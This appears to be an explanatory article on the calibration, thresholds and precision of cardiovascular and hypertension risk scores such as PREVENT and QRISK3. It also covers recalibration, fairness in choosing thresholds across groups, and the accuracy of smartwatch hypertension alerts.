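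Retraining the model can entrench the harm. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a rule that denies an artificial lung to patients with a predicted survival below 10%. Patients excluded by the rule die more often, and if the technology improves, nobody finds out that it could now save them. In the hypertension clinic, a retrained score would put the chance of success without a pharmacist at 20% instead of 40%, which would make the case for leaving those patients out look stronger.

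The proofs cover a simple setting, with one yes-or-no characteristic and a past in which either everyone or no one got the treatment, and hypertension clinics are more complicated. The proofs are also partly reassuring, because a clinic that gives high-risk patients a treatment that helps every group cannot produce this kind of self-fulfilling prophecy. The danger is greater when a low score leads the clinic to withdraw care, or when the drug harms some of the flagged patients. To find out whether the model makes patients better off, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly giving some clinicians access to it and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other clinicians' patients.

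## Miscalibration and what it does at the threshold

A clinic that acts at a predicted risk of 7.5% assumes that patients with that score have about a 7.5% risk. If their true risk is 5%, the clinic is actually acting at a threshold of 5% instead of the 7.5% it intended, even if the score ranks patients perfectly.

### Average, slope and curve

The simplest measure of calibration is the observed-to-expected ratio (O/E), the number of events that occurred divided by the number the score predicted. A ratio below 1 means that the score overstates risk on average, and a ratio above 1 means that it understates it. Some papers report the inverse, expected over observed. Percentages can also mislead, because they depend on whether the gap is divided by predicted or observed risk. In *Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models*, a study of about 79,000 Chinese adults, the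 PCE had an O/E of 0.65 in men. The researchers call this a 35% overestimate, which is relative to predicted risk, but relative to observed risk the overestimate is 54%.

A correct average can hide two opposite errors. Suppose a score gives half of a clinic's patients a risk of 2% when 4% of them have an event, and gives the other half 12% when 10% do. Predicted and observed risk both average 7%. The calibration slope reveals the problem. As predicted risk rises by 10 points, observed risk rises by only 6, so the slope is 0.6 and the predictions are too spread out. When the fitted line starts near zero, a slope above 1 also means that the score understates risk. (Some researchers fit the slope to log odds instead, so slopes from two papers may not be comparable.)

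A calibration curve plots observed against predicted risk across the whole range, usually in ten groups of patients. It is the most useful of the three for a clinic because it shows the observed risk near the clinic's own threshold. Ten groups can be too coarse to show this accurately. *Development and validation of a new algorithm for improved cardiovascular risk prediction*, which presents the newer British score QR4, used a hundred.

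Good discrimination doesn't guarantee good calibration, since discrimination depends only on the order of the predictions. Among the Chinese men, the PCE, a Chinese score called China-PAR and PREVENT had similar C-statistics of 0.675, 0.685 and 0.685, but their O/E ratios were 0.65, 0.82 and 1.29. If those ratios held at every level of risk, a man with a predicted risk of 7.5% would have a true risk of 4.9%, 6.2% or 9.7%, depending on which score his doctor used.

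### A 7.5% threshold when the score is wrong

If a score overstates every risk by half, a patient who scores 7.5%, the American threshold for drug treatment, has a true risk of 5%. With a relative risk reduction of 25%, the number needed to treat (NNT) rises from 53 to 80. The table also shows the reverse error, in which the score gives two thirds of the true risk.

| | Score overstates risk | Score is accurate | Score understates risk |
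|---|---|---|---|
| True risk of a patient scored at 7.5% | 5% | 7.5% | 11.25% |
| NNT for that patient | 80 | 53 | 36 |
| Score of a patient whose true risk is 7.5% | 11.25% | 7.5% | 5% |

The 7.5% threshold implied that ten years of treatment is about 1/53 as bad as a cardiovascular event. At that ratio, treating 1,000 people with a true risk of 5% prevents 12.5 events but imposes a burden equal to 19 events. If the score understates risk so that 1,000 people with a true risk of 11% score 7.3%, they are not flagged, although treating them would prevent 27.5 events for the same burden.

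The second error may harm American patients with stage 1 hypertension less than this suggests. Unflagged patients still qualify for a drug if lifestyle change fails, so many lose months of treatment rather than years. The guideline gives wrongly flagged patients no similar later chance to avoid the drug.

### The calibration term of net benefit

Hoessly splits net benefit into two terms. With s the share of patients flagged and t the threshold, they are:

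s/(1 − t) × (average predicted risk among flagged patients − t)

s/(1 − t) × (precision − average predicted risk among flagged patients)

The first term is the net benefit expected if the score's predicted risks were accurate. The second, the calibration term, adjusts this for the observed outcomes. It is negative when the score overstates the risk of the patients it flags.

Hoessly concludes that miscalibration matters most when a score flags many patients and at lower thresholds. It matters more at lower thresholds because more patients are flagged. The factor 1/(1 − t) alone would have the opposite effect, since it is smaller at low thresholds (1.05 at 5%, compared with 1.43 at 30%). The invented clinic of 1,000 adults flags 430 people at a threshold of 5% and 95 at 30%. If the score overstates flagged patients' risk by two percentage points, net benefit is lower than predicted by about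 9 true positives per 1,000 patients at the 5% threshold and by fewer than 3 at 30%. A clinic that uses a low threshold because phone calls are cheap should still check calibration.

The calibration term can be misleading when a score understates risk, because it is then positive and can be mistaken for a benefit. Suppose the clinic's score gives everyone half their true risk. At a threshold of 10%, the clinic flags only the 150 people whose true risk is at least 20%, of whom 65 have hypertension. The calibration term is +0.036, but total net benefit is 0.056, less than the 0.060 that an accurate score would give. If the score instead gave 10% to people whose true risk was 5%, the clinic would flag 430 people and net benefit would be 0.053. To detect that a score understates risk, the clinic has to look at the event rate among the patients it did not flag.

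The threshold determines whether overstating or understating risk is more dangerous. Overstated risks can make a score worse than flagging nobody, mostly at thresholds above the population's event rate, while understated risks can make it worse than flagging everybody, mostly at thresholds below that rate. For a group with an average risk of 5%, the main danger is overstatement when the clinic uses a 7.5% threshold for drugs, and understatement when it uses a 2% threshold for phone calls. Errors that move nobody across the threshold change no decisions. A miscalibrated score can also do no worse than flagging everybody or flagging nobody at any threshold, as in one of Hoessly's examples, where the score gives 80% to people whose true risk is 90% and 20% to people whose true risk is 10%.

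### Why predictions stop matching outcomes

The most common cause of miscalibration is probably a difference in event rates between the patients in the training data and those a clinic sees. *Risk-enhancing factors and social determinants of health in risk assessment* reports that the Pooled Cohort Equations (PCE) overestimated risk by 22% to 48% across groups in research cohorts, but by 68% to 125% among members of Kaiser Permanente Southern California, a large health system.

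How a hospital codes diagnoses also matters, because its records determine what counts as an event. The Kaiser figures count a heart attack only when it was the main diagnosis. Counting secondary diagnoses as well reduced the largest overestimate from 125% to 106% in the same patients. A clinic that changes its coding rules can therefore make a score look better or worse.

Developers can create miscalibration when the outcome is rare. They sometimes discard most of the patients who had no event so that the model trains on equal numbers of patients with and without one. If 5% of patients have the event, this means keeping one in 19 of the others. It multiplies every patient's predicted odds (the chance of an event divided by the chance of no event) by about 19, so a patient with a true risk of 7.5% scores 61%. The ranking barely changes, so the AUROC does not reveal the error. Dividing the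 predicted odds by 19 corrects it, provided someone recorded how many patients the developers discarded.

A score can overestimate cardiovascular risk if it doesn't account for deaths from other causes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 elderly people have a cardiovascular event within five years, 300 others then die of cancer, and 60 of the remaining 600 have an event in the next five years. The true ten-year risk is 16%. The Kaplan–Meier method, a standard way to deal with people who leave a study early, gives 19% because it assumes that the people who died of cancer would otherwise have had events at the same rate as the survivors. *Predictive performance of a competing risk cardiovascular prediction tool CRISK* compares QRISK3, the British score, with a model that accounts for such deaths. QRISK3 overpredicted at higher levels of risk, and the newer model overpredicted less.

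PREVENT adjusts for deaths from non-cardiovascular causes, but Harris, Bilker and Hennessy (2026), in *Heterogeneous competing causes of death and transportability of the PREVENT equations*, argue that the adjustment is too crude. It puts cancer, overdose, suicide and injury into one category, so it reflects the mix of deaths in the training data. They expect PREVENT to underestimate cardiovascular risk in groups with many overdoses, suicides and injuries, such as veterans, and to overestimate it where cancer dominates. The errors in published validations are consistent with this, but nobody has tested the mechanism directly. The effect may also be too small to explain much of the error, since Harris and colleagues acknowledge that competing deaths have little effect on predictions for younger patients, and many overdose deaths occur at younger ages.

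Treatment during follow-up is another cause. In *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure*, researchers found that PREVENT underestimated the risk of heart attack and stroke in people not exposed to statins, whereas the PCE came closer. A score with a perfect overall O/E may therefore still be too low for deciding whether to start a drug. (People who go years without a statin differ from other patients in other ways too, so the comparison is not a clean one.)

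Drift arises when any of these conditions changes after a clinic adopts a score. For example, smoking may become less common, more people may take statins, or a laboratory may change its tests. Even new blood pressure cuffs could cause drift. In Krishnan and colleagues' figures for a 50-year-old woman, each extra 10 mm Hg raises her PREVENT risk by about 17% in relative terms. If a clinic's new cuffs read 5 mm Hg lower than the old ones, a patient who used to score 7.5% would score about 6.9% and no longer be flagged.

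### How well PREVENT and QRISK3 are calibrated

The broadest evidence on PREVENT comes from *Multinational validation of the PREVENT and SCORE2 cardiovascular risk equations*, in which Neuen, Major and colleagues tested it on 6.4 million people in 44 cohorts and 18 randomised trials and found generally good calibration across regions. PREVENT may still be miscalibrated for a particular clinic's patients.

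Au, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed 542,848 Kaiser members in Southern California for up to ten years in *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander Groups*. The table converts their ratios to observed-to-expected (O/E) form and shows what each would mean for a patient scored at 7.5%, if the same ratio held at every level of risk.

| Group | O/E for PREVENT's base equation | True risk at a score of 7.5% | NNT at a 25% relative reduction |
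|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1.19 | 8.9% | 45 |
| Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander | 1.16 | 8.7% | 46 |
| Asian, all groups | 0.85 | 6.4% | 63 |
| Filipino | 0.94 | 7.1% | 57 |
| Chinese | 0.78 | 5.8% | 69 |
| Korean | 0.72 | 5.4% | 74 |

The score probably understates White members' risk by less than the table suggests. About 30% of the whole cohort had no smoking status on record, and Au and colleagues counted them all as non-smokers, which lowers the predictions for any who smoked. They also used the Kaplan–Meier method, which overstates observed risk where many people die of other causes.

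The differences between groups are more convincing because a second Californian health system shows a similar pattern. *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* (Yan, Bacong and colleagues, 2025) reports calibration slopes of 1.18 in White patients, 1.16 in Black patients, 1.02 in Hispanic patients and 0.84 in Asian patients. Among Asian patients, the slope was 0.99 for those of Indian origin and 0.73 for those of Chinese origin.

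Calibration also varies between health systems. The American College of Cardiology's *How Well Does the PREVENT Model Predict 10-Year ASCVD Risk* (2025) summarises a study of 270,320 patients in four academic health systems. PREVENT underestimated the risk of heart attack and stroke at Mass General Brigham, Mount Sinai and Vanderbilt, but its estimates were close at Penn Medicine. The underestimation was greater for women at Mass General Brigham and Vanderbilt, and for men at Mount Sinai, so a correction developed in one system could make predictions worse in another.

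In *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT risk score*, Mathew, Khan and colleagues found a calibration slope of 1.09 for PREVENT among 2.5 million American veterans. Its predicted risks were close to the observed rates, although its C-statistic of 0.65 shows that it did not separate higher-risk from lower-risk veterans well. For heart attack and stroke, the slope was 1.15 with PREVENT and 0.51 with the PCE. Mathew and colleagues describe the slopes as similar across racial and ethnic groups, but Harris and colleagues cite a slope of 1.29 for Black veterans from the same study.

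Some diseases produce larger errors than any of these. In people with rheumatoid arthritis, 2.25 times as many heart attacks and strokes occurred as PREVENT predicted, according to *Performance of the Predicting Risk of Cardiovascular Disease Events Calculator*. The older PCE were closer, with a ratio of 1.38. A clinic with many such patients should not rely on PREVENT's percentages for them.

The main finding for QRISK3 is that it overestimates risk, particularly in older people. In *Independent External Validation and Head-to-Head Comparison* (2026), QRISK3, PREVENT and SCORE2 all overestimated risk when applied to about 502,000 people in UK Biobank. UK Biobank's volunteers are healthier than the average Briton, so the scores may overestimate risk less in ordinary practice. *Stroke risk in older British men* tested QRISK3 on stroke alone and found reasonable calibration overall, despite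 weak discrimination.

### One patient near the threshold

A score can be well calibrated for a group and still be unreliable for one person, partly because blood pressure varies between readings. Suppose a patient's usual systolic pressure is 135 and single readings vary around it with a standard deviation of 10 mm Hg, an invented but plausible figure. If the usual pressure gives a score of 7.5%, about one reading in three will give a score below 6.4% or above 8.8%. Averaging readings from four visits narrows that range to between 6.9% and 8.1%.

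The same noise has a larger effect on whether the score is used at all. The American guideline applies the 7.5% threshold only in stage 1, and about six in ten of this patient's single systolic readings would fall outside the stage 1 range of 130–139. If readings were averaged over four visits, about three in ten of the averages would still fall outside it. For such a patient, another week of home monitoring would probably help more than a better model. But the doctor should be careful about entering home readings into an equation built mainly on clinic readings, because home readings tend to be lower and will reduce the predicted risk.

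Perfectly calibrated models can also disagree about the same person. Suppose 6% of 55-year-old men have an event within ten years, as do 9% of those who smoke and 7% of those who smoke but have healthy kidneys. For a 55-year-old man who smokes and has healthy kidneys, a model that uses only age and sex would give 6%, one that adds smoking would give 9%, and one that also adds kidney health would give 7%. Each score is the event rate in a different group to which he belongs, and none is his one true risk.

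In a Brazilian cohort, PREVENT and the PCE were about equally good at identifying people with calcium in their coronary arteries (AUROC 0.78 and 0.79). *PREVENT vs PCE thresholds for coronary artery calcium referral* reports that they still put 30% of people in different risk categories. Most of these people (24.6% of the cohort) had a risk of at least 7.5% on the PCE but below 7.5% on PREVENT. The PCE give higher percentages in general, so using the same cutoff for both exaggerates the disagreement, and matching the thresholds would remove much of it.

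A fairer comparison is between the base version of PREVENT and the full version, which adds the optional predictors. Among White Kaiser members, the two versions discriminated almost equally well (C-statistics of 0.767 and 0.764), but the average predicted risk was a quarter lower with the full version. A patient who scores 7.5% on the base version could easily score 5.6% on the full one. A clinic therefore has to specify the version of the score along with the threshold, and a doctor can reasonably consider anyone between about 6% and 9% borderline.

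### The Boston study of uncontrolled hypertension

*Accounting for racial bias and social determinants of health* (Hu, Cordella and colleagues, 2025) studied 164,041 Boston Medical Center patients with hypertension or raised readings. Its models predict which patients had at least one systolic reading above 160 between 2012 and 2020. They use age, smoking, race, language, depression, income and unmet needs such as food and transport, but leave out earlier blood pressure readings so that they would work for people whom doctors rarely see. The best model had an AUROC of 0.745.

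Hu and colleagues then trained separate models for Black and White patients. With a threshold of 50% for both, the false-positive rate (the share of patients without the outcome whom the model flags) was 27.7% for Black patients and 5.9% for White patients, a ratio of 4.7. But the models missed more of the White patients who had the outcome (74%) than of the Black patients who did (43%). To bring the share of missed cases to 25% in both groups, they lowered the threshold to 29.6% for Black patients and 24.5% for White patients.

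The table applies their error rates to 1,000 patients of each race, using the actual shares with a very high reading (46% of Black patients and 29% of White patients).

| Per 1,000 patients | Black, 50% threshold | Black, new threshold | White, 50% threshold | White, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 411 | 567 | 119 | 553 |
| Cases found | 262 | 345 | 77 | 219 |
| Cases missed | 199 | 115 | 216 | 73 |
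| False alarms | 149 | 222 | 42 | 334 |

The new thresholds find many more cases in both groups, but false alarms among White patients rise eightfold. Each extra case found comes with about two extra false alarms among White patients and about 0.9 among Black patients. Hu and colleagues defend this trade-off by arguing that a missed case leads to worse long-term outcomes, while a false alarm only means offering support to someone who may not need it. Their argument is reasonable when the support is a call from a care manager, but would be much less so if a false alarm led to a prescription.

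The original gap alone does not establish that the models are biased, though Hu and colleagues conclude from it that they are. When an outcome is more common in one group, even a well-calibrated model will usually flag a larger share of that group at any given threshold, including a larger share of its members without the outcome. Telling bias from a difference in event rates requires knowing whether Black and White patients with the same predicted risk had the outcome equally often, but Hu and colleagues report no calibration measure.

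Resampling also makes the new thresholds hard to interpret. Hu and colleagues report removing some Black patients from the data so that the share with the outcome matched the 29% among White patients. If the final model was trained on that reduced sample, a prediction of 29.6% for a Black patient corresponds to a true risk of about 46% at the hospital. Two nearly equal thresholds would then represent very different true risks, and Black patients would need a much higher risk than White patients to get help.

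The outcome may also depend on how often a patient's blood pressure is measured. A patient with forty readings has more chances of having one above 160 than a patient with three, so the models may partly predict who visits the hospital often.

### Should groups have different thresholds?

The action threshold, H/(H + B), depends on race or sex only if they change the harm or benefit of acting. If a score is well calibrated in every group and a needless phone call bothers everyone equally, a single threshold gives the highest net benefit, and two patients with the same risk get the same offer. Error rates will still differ between groups with different event rates, and an imperfect score generally cannot equalise both false-positive and missed-case rates across those groups while staying calibrated. In Boston, equalising the rate of missed cases left White patients with the higher false-positive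 rate, 47% against 41%.

Those who favour separate thresholds can reply that real scores are not well calibrated in every group. If PREVENT is as miscalibrated as it was at Kaiser, a true risk of 7.5% corresponds to a score of about 10.4% for Korean patients and 6.3% for White patients. A single score threshold would then correspond to a different true risk in each group. Events can also be missing from the records of people who rarely get care. A score trained on such records will look calibrated for these people while understating their risk, and a lower threshold could compensate.

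The practical difficulty is choosing the groups. A single threshold for "Asian" patients would be too high for most Filipinos and too low for most Koreans. Also, 24% of Asian members at Kaiser had not specified an ethnicity. Smaller groups fit better but contain fewer events, so their ratios are less certain.

Separate thresholds by race would also bring back race, which PREVENT's developers chose to remove. In Northwestern University Feinberg School of Medicine's *New Tool Predicts Cardiovascular Disease Risk More Accurately* (2025), Sadiya Khan, who led the equations' development, says that leaving race out may underestimate risk in people who are more likely to experience racism, which itself raises cardiovascular risk. Measuring deprivation directly is an alternative, but PREVENT's full equation, which does so, had mixed results at Kaiser. Compared with the base equation, it improved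 the O/E for Asian members from 0.85 to 1.04 and worsened it for White members from 1.19 to 1.59. Missing urine and blood sugar tests may explain part of this.

For prescriptions, it is probably better to use one threshold for true risk and check calibration in each group large enough to measure. If the percentages are wrong for a group, the clinic should correct them rather than quietly adjust that group's threshold, which would leave the doctor and patient discussing a wrong number. Separate thresholds make more sense where the burden of treatment differs, as it does with frailty. For outreach like that in Boston, a clinic worried about missed cases can lower the shared threshold for everyone.

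### Recalibrating a score

Recalibration keeps a score's ranking and corrects its percentages. The usual formula is

corrected log odds = a + b × original log odds

Logistic recalibration replaces the log-odds of each predicted risk with a + b × the original log-odds. Changing only a raises or lowers all predictions together, and changing b alters their spread. If a score predicts an average risk of 6% but 4% of patients have an event, setting b to 1 and a to −0.43 roughly corrects the average. A patient who scored 7.5% then scores 5.0%, and only patients who originally scored about 11% or more stay at or above a 7.5% threshold. More flexible methods fit a curve instead of a straight line, and the most drastic option is to retrain the model on local data.

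A clinic can estimate a from just the average predicted risk and a reliable local event rate, but estimating b requires predictions and outcomes for individual patients. For scores that cover whole countries, public statistics can supply part of the data needed for recalibration. The developers of SCORE2-HF, a European heart failure score, recalibrated it with national or regional figures on incidence and risk factors, according to *Prediction of incident heart failure in individuals without prior cardiovascular disease*. *Race and Ethnicity in Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction for Multiethnic Populations* describes separate versions of SCORE2 for four groups of European countries, which let doctors keep one threshold while the predicted percentages vary by region.

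The number of events limits how precisely a single clinic can measure calibration. The margin of error on an O/E ratio is roughly 2 divided by the square root of the number of events, so 100 events give about ±20% and 400 give about ±10%. A practice with 5,000 adults at an average ten-year risk of 5% would see about 25 events a year and need four years to reach 100. It would need 40 years to reach 100 events in a group making up a tenth of its patients. Most clinics will therefore have to use figures from a larger health system.

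If a health system waits ten years to check a ten-year prediction, drift may also have made the result out of date. Neuen and colleagues derived scaling factors that convert PREVENT's estimates to periods of one to nine years. They intended these for research and trial recruitment, but a health system could use them to compare predictions with outcomes after two or three years.

Recalibration usually improves predictions on average, but it does not always correct the errors in particular groups. At Kaiser, it brought the PCE's predictions closer to observed risk in every group except White women and left the C-statistic unchanged. *Cardiovascular disease risk prediction in multi-ethnic Asian populations* recalibrated an American equation in one Singaporean cohort and tested it in another. The recalibrated equation performed better than the original, but its predictions were still inaccurate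 for Chinese men, Chinese women and Malay women. A clinic should likewise test a recalibrated score on patients whose data were not used to recalibrate it.

*Performance of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk in Electronic Health Record-Based Clinical Practice* (Hong, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared recalibrating PREVENT with retraining it on local records at Duke University's health system. Both left discrimination almost unchanged and improved calibration only modestly. PREVENT also understated risk more when the researchers filled in missing test results with typical values, so better record-keeping may help as much as changes to the statistical model. According to AJMC (2026), the Duke team advises health systems to check calibration in subgroups and consider recalibration before deployment, "particularly when absolute risk thresholds guide treatment".

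Harris and colleagues would have a health system also collect causes of death. If their explanation is right, adjusting a and b cannot remove errors that come from a different mix of deaths, because those errors vary with age and time. The researchers suggest that future equations at least separate cancer from other non-cardiovascular deaths, which would require rebuilding the score.

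## Precision and recall in the care pathway

Even a well-calibrated score flags some patients needlessly and misses others. In an invented example, a clinic has 10,000 adult patients, 1,000 of whom will have uncontrolled blood pressure at their next review, as judged by 24-hour monitoring. The clinic is choosing between two thresholds for a score that predicts this outcome.

| | Threshold of 10% | Threshold of 30% |
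|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 40% |
| Specificity | 70% | 95% |
| Flagged patients | 3,500 | 850 |
| Flagged correctly | 800 | 400 |
| Flagged needlessly | 2,700 | 450 |
| Precision | 23% | 47% |
| Cases missed | 200 | 600 |

At a specificity of 70%, the score needlessly flags 2,700 of the 9,000 patients whose blood pressure is under control, more than three times the number of cases it finds. The higher threshold doubles precision but halves recall.

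### Which threshold is better

Net benefit weighs the cases found against the needless flags. The clinic might set the ratio of harm to benefit at 1 to 9 if the action is a phone call, or 3 to 7 if it is adding a drug.

| Harm to benefit | Net benefit at the 10% threshold | Net benefit at the 30% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 0.080 − 0.270 × 1/9 = **0.050** | 0.040 − 0.045 × 1/9 = 0.035 |
| 3 to 7 | 0.080 − 0.270 × 3/7 = −0.036 | 0.040 − 0.045 × 3/7 = **0.021** |

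For the same score and patients, the lower threshold is better for the phone call and the higher one is better for the drug. For the drug, the lower threshold is worse than flagging nobody, because its precision of 23% is below the 30% that a ratio of 3 to 7 requires.

Precision can mislead a clinic comparing two thresholds, because it averages over everyone flagged. Lowering the threshold from 30% to 10% flags another 2,650 patients, of whom only 400 (15%) have uncontrolled pressure. The lower threshold's overall precision of 23% therefore doesn't justify choosing it in a clinic that would act at a risk of 20%.

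### Why rare outcomes lower precision

The clinic's precision also depends on how common the outcome is. In the table, recall and specificity stay the same, and only the share of patients with uncontrolled pressure changes.

| Share with the outcome | Precision with 80% recall and 70% specificity | Precision with 40% recall and 95% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 7% |
| 5% | 12% | 30% |
| 10% | 23% | 47% |
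| 30% | 53% | 77% |

*Multi-horizon machine learning for population-level hypertension risk stratification in the UK Biobank* shows the same effect in real data. Naik, Olier and colleagues (2026) followed 246,286 people who had no hypertension when they joined. They trained seven kinds of model to predict a first diagnosis within five periods, using 131 characteristics such as blood pressure, age, weight and walking pace.

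The main measure was average precision, which is precision averaged over all levels of recall as the threshold falls. A model that ranked people at random would have an average precision about equal to the share of people with the outcome. The table gives the best model for three of the periods.

| Diagnosis within | Share diagnosed | Average precision | Ratio to random ranking | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
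| 2 years | 0.67% | 0.04 | 5.7 | 0.79 |
| 5 years | 2.36% | 0.11 | 4.6 | 0.79 |
| 10 years | 6.82% | 0.22 | 3.3 | 0.77 |

AUROC stayed between about 0.75 and 0.79 across all five periods, so the models ranked people about equally well. Average precision rose nearly sixfold because ten times as many people had a diagnosis within ten years as within two. Relative to random ranking, the ten-year model improved precision less than the two-year model did.

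Rarity also makes published models hard to compare. Naik and colleagues point to an earlier five-year model with an F1 score of 0.87, compared with 0.24 for their own ten-year model. But 49% of the people in the earlier model's data had the outcome, far more than a clinic would normally see.

Naik and colleagues then set each model's threshold at the share of people with the outcome. The two-year model found 99% of cases with a precision of 0.8%, which by their figures means it flagged about 84% of people. The model for diagnoses between two and five years flagged everyone. The ten-year model flagged about a third of people and found 71% of cases, with a precision of 15%.

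The models probably flagged so many patients because the researchers tuned them with extra weight on the rare cases, which raises predicted risks in much the same way as discarding patients without the outcome. The models' Brier scores fit this explanation. A Brier score is the average squared gap between prediction and outcome, so lower is better. For the two-year period, the model scored 0.0076, while giving everyone the average risk would have scored 0.0067. For two to five years, the figures were 0.0210 and 0.0166. A clinic could still use the models' ranking of patients, but it would have to recalibrate the percentages before applying an action threshold.

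Some of the people counted as false positives probably did develop hypertension. The outcome was a recorded diagnosis, so anyone whose hypertension went unnoticed by a doctor was counted as healthy. However, nobody has tested the models outside UK Biobank, and few clinics record walking pace.

### Predicting uncontrolled pressure within a year

An earlier paper, *Predictive Models for Sustained, Uncontrolled Hypertension and Hypertensive Crisis* (Nguyen, Anderson and colleagues, 2024), is closer to the invented clinic. It used the records of 142,897 patients at Atrium Health, a hospital network around Charlotte, North Carolina. Each patient had a reading of at least 140/90 at a visit in 2018 and left without a new class of blood pressure drug.

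One model predicts sustained uncontrolled hypertension, defined as two more readings at that level, or one of at least 180/120, within a year. The other predicts hypertensive crisis, defined as at least one reading of 180/120 or higher.

| | Sustained uncontrolled hypertension | Hypertensive crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Share with the outcome | 41.67% | 4.53% |
| C-statistic | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Average gap between predicted and observed risk | 1.5 points | 0.9 points |
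| Thresholds tested for net benefit | 50% to 70% | up to 20% |

The crisis model ranks patients better, but most of its flags will still be wrong. A C-statistic of 0.81 is compatible with, for example, 70% recall and 76% specificity. At an outcome rate of 4.53%, that gives a precision of about 12%, or one correct flag in eight. Flagging every patient for sustained hypertension, without a model, would have a precision of 42%.

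Both models had a higher net benefit than flagging everybody or nobody across the tested thresholds. For sustained hypertension, though, those thresholds are too high for the actions Nguyen and colleagues propose, which are a conversation about stronger medication or a call from a care manager. Even the lowest threshold gives a needless call the same weight as a missed case. If the clinic considers a call worthwhile at a 10% risk, it might do about as well by calling everyone with a high reading. The model is probably more useful for expensive actions, such as a place on a hypertension management programme.

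The choice of patients may also make the results look better than they should. Nguyen and colleagues excluded people who died before the end of 2019 and people with no blood pressure reading in the following year. Nobody can identify these patients at the first visit, and a crisis model should find people who will die of a stroke within months. The researchers consider the bias from missing readings minor because few patients lacked one. They also tested the models on each county after training them on the others, and the C-statistics fell only slightly, to 0.70 and 0.79.

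*The wearable on your wrist can predict blood pressure crisis events* (Sarwar, 2026) reports more recent research that used consumer wearables to predict hypertensive crises up to three days in advance. Crises are extremely rare over such a short period. If 4.53% of patients each had one crisis at a random time during the year, about 0.04% would have one in any three-day period. Even with 90% recall and 95% specificity, only about one alert in 150 would be correct.

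### Apple's choice of threshold

Two watch features show how companies have handled the same trade-off. Apple's hypertension notifications, which American regulators cleared in September 2025, are for adults not diagnosed with hypertension and do not give blood pressure readings. An optical sensor measures changes in blood volume under the skin, and a model turns these measurements into risk scores. The software averages the scores over 30 days and sends an alert if the average passes a threshold.

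Apple chose an alert threshold that favored high specificity while still alerting a substantial share of people with hypertension (*Hypertension Notification Feature on Apple Watch*, 2025). It then tested the feature against home cuff readings taken twice a day for 30 days. Of 1,863 people with enough data, 585 had an average of at least 130/80. The watch alerted 241 of them, a recall of 41.2%, and specificity was 92.3%. Some accounts, including *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension* (Lin, 2026), misprint 241 as 214, which would make recall 36.6%.

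Recall was higher for more severe hypertension, at 53.7% for stage 2 and 29.6% for stage 1, but the watch still missed 130 people with stage 2. Of the 99 people who received an alert but did not have hypertension, 53 had elevated blood pressure, the category just below stage 1, and might have benefited from talking to a doctor anyway.

The test covered one 30-day period, but the feature starts a new evaluation every 30 days. If evaluations were independent, a 7.7% chance of a false alarm in one period would become about a 62% chance of at least one in twelve periods. The real figure must be lower, because a person who gets no alert in one month is likely to get none in the next, but it is probably well above 7.7%. Recall should also rise with repeated evaluations. Anyone choosing the threshold would need the false-alarm rate and recall for a year of use.

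### What an alert means at different ages

In February 2026 Jordana Cohen and colleagues published an analysis in JAMA of what Apple's figures would mean for the American population. TechTarget's *Apple Watch could miss hypertension diagnoses in seniors* reports that they used survey data on 3,983 adults who were unaware of having hypertension. The University of Utah's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch’s Ability* gives the results by group.

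| Group | Chance of hypertension beforehand | After an alert | With no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 14% | 47% | 10% |
| 60 or over | 45% | 81% | 34% |
| Hispanic adults | 24% | 63% | 17% |
| Non-Hispanic Black adults | 36% | 75% | 26% |

People with hypertension are 5.35 times as likely to get an alert as people without it (41.2% divided by 7.7%). An alert multiplies the odds of hypertension by this likelihood ratio, and no alert multiplies them by 0.64. For someone aged 60 or over, the odds start at 45 to 55, or 0.82. An alert raises them to 4.4, which is a probability of 81%.

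MedTech Dive reports that, across all ages, 69% of people who receive an alert have hypertension and 79% of people who receive no alert do not have it. About one in five people without an alert therefore has the condition.

The table's results match those obtained by assuming the same recall and specificity at every age. In Apple's study, however, recall was higher and specificity lower among people aged 60 or over. For them, an alert is therefore probably somewhat weaker evidence of hypertension than the table suggests, and no alert is probably somewhat more reassuring. The opposite should hold for younger people.

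### False reassurance

Getting no alert from a watch does harm if it persuades someone to skip a proper measurement. A person over 60 who gets no alert still has a 34% risk of hypertension, and a person under 30 has a 10% risk. Both are far above any sensible threshold for a cuff reading. The absence of an alert is therefore not a reason to postpone routine checks, which are usually advised in the US every year from age 40 and every three to five years for younger adults without other risk factors, according to the University of Utah's summary.

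The harm from missed cases depends on how many people would have had a cuff check anyway. Among 1,000 people aged 60 or over, at Apple's recall, the watch would alert 185 of the 450 with hypertension and miss 265. If everyone alerted gets a cuff check, and the check finds every case, the watch helps those of the 185 who would otherwise have gone unchecked. It harms those of the 265 who would have had a check but skip it because no alert came.

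If half of these people would have had a check anyway, the watch finds about 93 cases that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. False reassurance would cancel that gain only if 70% of the people who got no alert, but would otherwise have had a check, skipped it. If 80% would have had a check anyway, the gain falls to 37 cases and disappears if about 17% skip theirs. The feature is therefore more useful to people who rarely see a doctor than to those who already have regular checks.

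Cohen and colleagues' analysis estimates probabilities and doesn't show what share of people would skip a check. Apple tries to limit the problem by telling users during set-up that not everyone with hypertension will get a notification. A clinic that uses a risk score should likewise avoid telling unflagged patients that they are "low risk". In the invented clinic, 600 of the 9,150 patients below the 30% threshold have uncontrolled pressure.

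### Google's watch and the office reading

*Detecting signs of hypertension using wearable sensors* (Google Research, November 2026) presented a system that combines a watch's optical and motion sensors. Google had already launched a blood pressure trends feature on its Pixel Watch in September (Mehta, 2026, *Your Pixel Watch now flags your risk of hypertension and diabetes*). The research paper, in *Nature*, compared the new system with an office cuff reading in 196 people and used 24-hour monitoring to determine who had hypertension.

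The watch detected 65.8% of people with hypertension and the office reading detected 55.3%, both at 90% specificity, according to a Chinese news report on the study (赵, *智能手表也能检测高血压了*, 2026). The difference was not statistically significant. Precision was 80.6% for the watch and 77.8% for the office reading, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*谷歌AI新研究*, 2026).

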